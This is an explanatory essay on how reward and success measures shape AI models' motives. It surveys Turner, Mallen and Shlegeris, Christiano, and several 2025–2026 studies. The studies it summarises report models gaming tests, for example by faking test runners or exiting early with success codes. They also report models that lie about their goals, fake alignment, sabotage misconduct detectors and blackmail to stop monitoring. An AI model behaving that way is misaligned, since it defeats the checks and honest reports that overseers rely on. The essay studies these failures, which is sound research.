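The August update was a harder case because two measures disagreed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a test in which simulated users push the model towards unsafe replies over long conversations about self-harm. The share of unsafe replies was 9.9% for the new Sol model, up from 3.3% for the version it replaced, though still lower than for versions before June. OpenAI released the model because it had seen no increase in bad responses in experiments with real users, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

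This resembles the GPT-4o decision, since a reassuring result from live users again outweighed a warning from another source. In OpenAI's favour, the live experiments tested for the harm itself, not just whether users liked the model, and the company deliberately makes the simulated conversations harder than ordinary use.

But a live experiment can easily miss a rare harm. If bad responses rose from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 3 in 10,000, a test with 10,000 conversations per version would on average include one bad response from the old version and three from the new, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. With 200,000 conversations per version, the counts would be about 20 and 60. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiment alongside the result, so readers can't judge how reassuring the result is.

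The cards also can't show whether testers now have real power to stop a launch, because OpenAI would not normally publish one for a version that testers blocked.

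## What a success measure leaves undetermined

The tests behind a release decision cover only a small part of the situations in which people will use a model, and the choice of success measure does not settle how the model will behave in the rest. When people say that a model "is optimised for" its success measure, they can mean that the measure determines which behaviour training reinforces, how the model acts in new situations, or what the model aims at.

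The claim about reinforcement is true, except that two runs with the same measure may reinforce different behaviour if the models try different things. The claim about new situations needs a further premise about which habits carry over from the training prompts. The claim about aims needs a stronger premise, that a model trained to score highly comes to pursue the score itself rather than something that usually accompanied a high score.

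### Three models with the same reward

Take the earlier example of a person who asks whether an invalid proof is valid. Suppose that everyone in training is a mathematician who welcomes corrections, and that the checker always has the right verdict. Pointing out the error then earns both the most approval and the full score. A model that aims at the truth would point it out every time, and so would a model that aims at approval or at the score. ("Aims at" is shorthand here for a pattern in what a model does across many situations. It implies nothing about feelings.)

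| Situation | Aims at the truth | Aims at approval | Aims at the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a mathematician who welcomes corrections, and a correct checker | Points out the error | Points out the error | Points out the error |
| After release: an amateur who is proud of the proof, and no checker | Points out the error | Praises the proof | Hard to predict |
| A test: the same mathematician, and a visible answer key that wrongly lists the proof as valid | Points out the error | Points out the error | Calls the proof valid |

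The three models respond identically to every training prompt, and rewards depend only on responses, so the models earn the same reward under any measure, even a perfect one. Different prompts might separate them. If the developer adds prompts from proud amateurs and bases the reward only on the checker's verdict, the approval-seeking model starts to earn less reward than the others.

The score-seeking model is harder to remove because it differs from the truthful one only on prompts where the truth earns a lower score. A developer can use such prompts to find out which model they have, but training on them with the faulty score would reinforce score-seeking.

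### Turner's case against reward as a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reinforcement learning probably won't produce systems that mainly pursue reward. Turner counts a system as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would press its own reward button instead of picking up the rubbish.

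The argument starts with how reward changes a model. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and moving the arm. If no computation about the button contributed, training doesn't strengthen any. The robot may later learn that the button changes its behaviour, but by then it acts to make rooms tidy. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of tidying rooms, so it leaves the button alone.

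Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that seek it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't mainly aim at that. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always comes with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for earning reward. Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the behaviour with the highest reward, but only under conditions that no real system meets, since a system that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

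Turner later restricted the argument to algorithms that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without planning ahead, which include much of the reinforcement learning used on language models. But the robot story assumes that ideas about reward form late in training, and a language model has been trained on text about graders and test suites before it receives its first reward. If it writes "the grader probably checks only the final number" and then succeeds, training can strengthen that reasoning along with the rest of its output. The essay describes a similar process in a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, and Turner acknowledges not having analysed the effect of pretraining.

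Variety in training may also help reasoning about reward spread. Turner notes that a habit suited to solving mazes is reinforced only in mazes, while reasoning about reward can be reinforced both there and in writing sonnets. The argument therefore shows that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seekers by definition, but it is much weaker as a prediction that they won't appear.

### What selection leaves open

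In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) ask which motives would lead a model to behave in ways that preserve those motives through training and into use. One answer is reward-seeking. Another is scheming, in which a model pursues a long-term goal and earns reward because it has to be in use to advance that goal. The third is a combination of narrower motives, such as passing tests and getting high scores from the reward model, which together can earn the same reward.

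With a flawed measure, all of these models would cheat whenever cheating raised their score, so we couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour in training. After release, a reward-seeker might keep doing whatever it expects a grader to reward. A schemer would probably seek power, which helps with almost any long-term goal. The patchwork could do nearly anything, including behaving much as it did in training.

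To predict which one a developer will get, we have to make assumptions about more than the reward. Habits from pretraining can survive if training never disturbs them. One general motive may take up fewer of the model's weights than many narrow ones, which favours reward-seeking and scheming. Narrow habits are quicker to apply, which favours the patchwork. A huge number of long-term goals would lead to scheming, so some version of it might be likely. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations against each other.

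The measure still matters on this view. If following instructions sometimes lowers the reward, training pushes against instruction-following. Correcting the measure removes that push but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow instructions. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* similarly notes that training can teach a model to game tasks even when every outcome label is correct.

The selection view also has gaps. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) acknowledges that the view leaves out what happens when a model reflects on its own motives, though such reflection might be the dominant influence. Motives could also change during use, as copies of a model pass memories to one another.

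### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to test for the third reading. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python) while the developer prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is

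grader gap = share of comprehensions when the grader favours them − share when the grader favours loops

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. If the two authorities did not conflict, a model might write comprehensions simply because the documents mentioned them so often.

The researchers applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the versions' leanings between users and developers changed much less. Honesty followed the same pattern. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. What the documents had implied about the grader strongly affected whether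 the late version behaved honestly, but had only a small effect on the early version.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues also count models that please the grader as a means to something else, so the evidence doesn't refute Turner, who doubted that models would value reward for its own sake. The results come from a version of o3 without safety training, so they don't show how strong the tendency was in the version people used.

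Reward-seeking is also distinct from reward hacking, since a model can skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without reasoning about graders. The two may still increase together. The grader gap was 86 points in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. The gap changed far less in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5.

According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had mainly been trying to learn how its scorer worked.

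### When cheating on code spread to other misconduct

A measure can also affect behaviour it never scores. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about ways to cheat and trained it in real programming environments. The cheats were simple, such as ending a program with a success code before any test had run.

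The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with imagined criminals and to pretend to be aligned, which nobody had trained it to do. When someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real goal was to hack Anthropic's servers, then wrote a harmless-sounding lie. When the researchers asked it to help code the safety study itself, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misconduct. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

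The researchers then changed the instructions during training but kept the reward the same. When they told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its other misconduct fell greatly. Strict warnings against cheating increased that other misconduct. Researchers call telling the model that cheating is acceptable "inoculation prompting", and Anthropic says it uses the method in training Claude.

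A likely explanation is that a model which cheats against instructions practices being a dishonest character, and that character also lies and sabotages. When the prompt permits the same cheat, it fits an obedient character. If so, the reward determined that the model would cheat, but a few words in the prompt did much to determine what it learned from cheating.

### Attempts to repeat the result

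Outside researchers reported mixed results in 2026. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) confirmed both halves of the finding with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail, and it learned to cheat almost every time. They then scored misconduct from 0 to 1 by averaging ten measures, including one from a scenario where the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system and one from a scenario where it could frame a human colleague. The five runs without permission to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly above models that hadn't learned to cheat. The runs with permission scored about the same as models that had never cheated.

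They also tried to give the model permission to cheat before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model adopted this view and defended it in debate. Yet after learning to cheat, the four runs with this training scored between 0.37 and 0.55, which was higher, and therefore worse, than all five runs without it. Chance alone would put the four highest scores in that group once in 126 tries, since there are 126 ways to choose four runs from nine.

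The model's stated opinion of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from cheating. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misconduct. When they instead used documents to create a new link between cheating and particular ethical views, the trained models did express those views. This is somewhat reassuring about the grader-gap experiments, which also relied on documents but implanted new facts about coding style.

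The UK AI Security Institute had more trouble producing wider misconduct. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Cheating was easy to produce, but wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one run, a small model framed its colleague in 65% of trials but gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of a standard set of questions. Permission to cheat had no clear benefit, though the researchers tested it on just one small model, with a drift penalty that may have already reduced the misconduct.

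When that penalty was stronger, models more often wrote reasoning that tried to solve the problem properly but then submitted a cheat. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs, but if the effect is real, the penalty could make cheating harder to spot.

The clearest negative result is in Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They gave gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 a wide range of tasks with exploitable rewards and let them discover the cheats unaided. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. But their scores stayed close to zero on the misconduct tests that Anthropic had used, apart from one scenario that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Adding strongly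 worded warnings against cheating had almost no effect, though it had made things worse in Anthropic's study.

Both models did misbehave widely after being trained to imitate insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks instead of a general disposition, perhaps because no documents had taught them to see "reward hacking" as a single trait. They also say the training may have been too weak. Several models have now learned to cheat for reward but behave very differently from one another in other situations.

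### Misconduct that waits for a cue

Good scores after training with a permission prompt may also be misleading. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate bad examples, such as insecure code or obvious lies, with a prompt that made the behaviour acceptable. The models then behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved when a new prompt resembled the one from training, even if the new prompt was innocent or meant the opposite.

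Mixing the bad examples with good ones hid the problem in much the same way. When 20% of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were good chat answers, it gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked for them in a format that looked like code. Some models remained misaligned in this format even after 10,000 further examples of good behaviour.

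These models learned by imitation, and the effect was smaller when they imitated their own answers or reasoned before answering, conditions closer to reinforcement learning. Permission also reduced misconduct even with the cue present, so it may still be worth using. In separate work, Anthropic reports that the benefit shrank in some cases with longer training. A developer who relies on permission prompts should therefore test the finished model on prompts that resemble its training tasks, including versions that forbid cheating.

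### "You get what you measure"

A measure could cause trouble even if no model ever schemed or sought reward, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019), under the heading "You get what you measure". Christiano contrasts persuading someone to vote for a candidate with helping them work out whether they should. Trial and error works well for persuasion, because the result is visible and comes soon, but badly for helping, because nobody can easily score whether the vote led to the kind of society the person wanted. Christiano worries that machine learning will make society much better at tasks like persuasion than at tasks like helping, until people can no longer steer towards what they care about.

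**Training favours what developers can measure.** This is hard to dispute as a claim about reinforcement. The best objection is that abilities carry over to tasks nobody scores, so measuring part of what matters may improve the rest. This weakens the premise, but developers can't count on the improvement, because the experiments on cheating show that bad conduct can carry over too, and that small changes in the set-up affect whether it does.

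**Much of what matters can't be measured, or can be measured only late.** Developers can reply that they don't need to measure the final outcome if they can recognise progress towards it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe training that rewards a model for steps that look likely to advance a distant result. The surrogate index also relies on early signs, but it needs records of past outcomes. No such records exist for a society in which AI advises most voters, so the people judging each step would have to rely on their own understanding. The developers' reply is therefore strong for delayed outcomes that have happened many times before, but weak for new ones.

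**The gap grows as AI becomes more capable.** A more capable system can search through more ways to raise a score, including some its developers haven't thought of. Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate the problem, wrote in 2026 that monitoring models and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

Yet greater ability also raises the average score for honest work. In the earlier programming example, hidden tests had to catch 58% of gamed programs for honest work to score better on average than gaming. If the model learned to solve 90% of problems honestly instead of 40%, the tests would need to catch only about 5%. Greater ability can therefore shrink the problem on a fixed set of tasks, but developers keep moving to harder tasks, where honest success is rare again and checking takes more skill.

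AI can also improve measurement by writing tests, reading far more transcripts than people can, and looking for flaws in a scoring rule before training begins. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026), AI agents developed training methods that reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. This is probably the strongest reply to Christiano, because it means that AI can get better at measuring success as it gets better at gaming the measure. But researchers could already describe and score all ten behaviours. Anthropic calls its evaluations proxies for real misconduct and hasn't tested whether the gains survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

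Whether the gap grows therefore depends on which improves faster, and this may well differ between fields. In software, a better model can write more thorough tests, and running them soon exposes many of its mistakes. In advice about how to live or vote, a better model can also produce a more convincing assessment of its advice, and people may have no independent way to check it.
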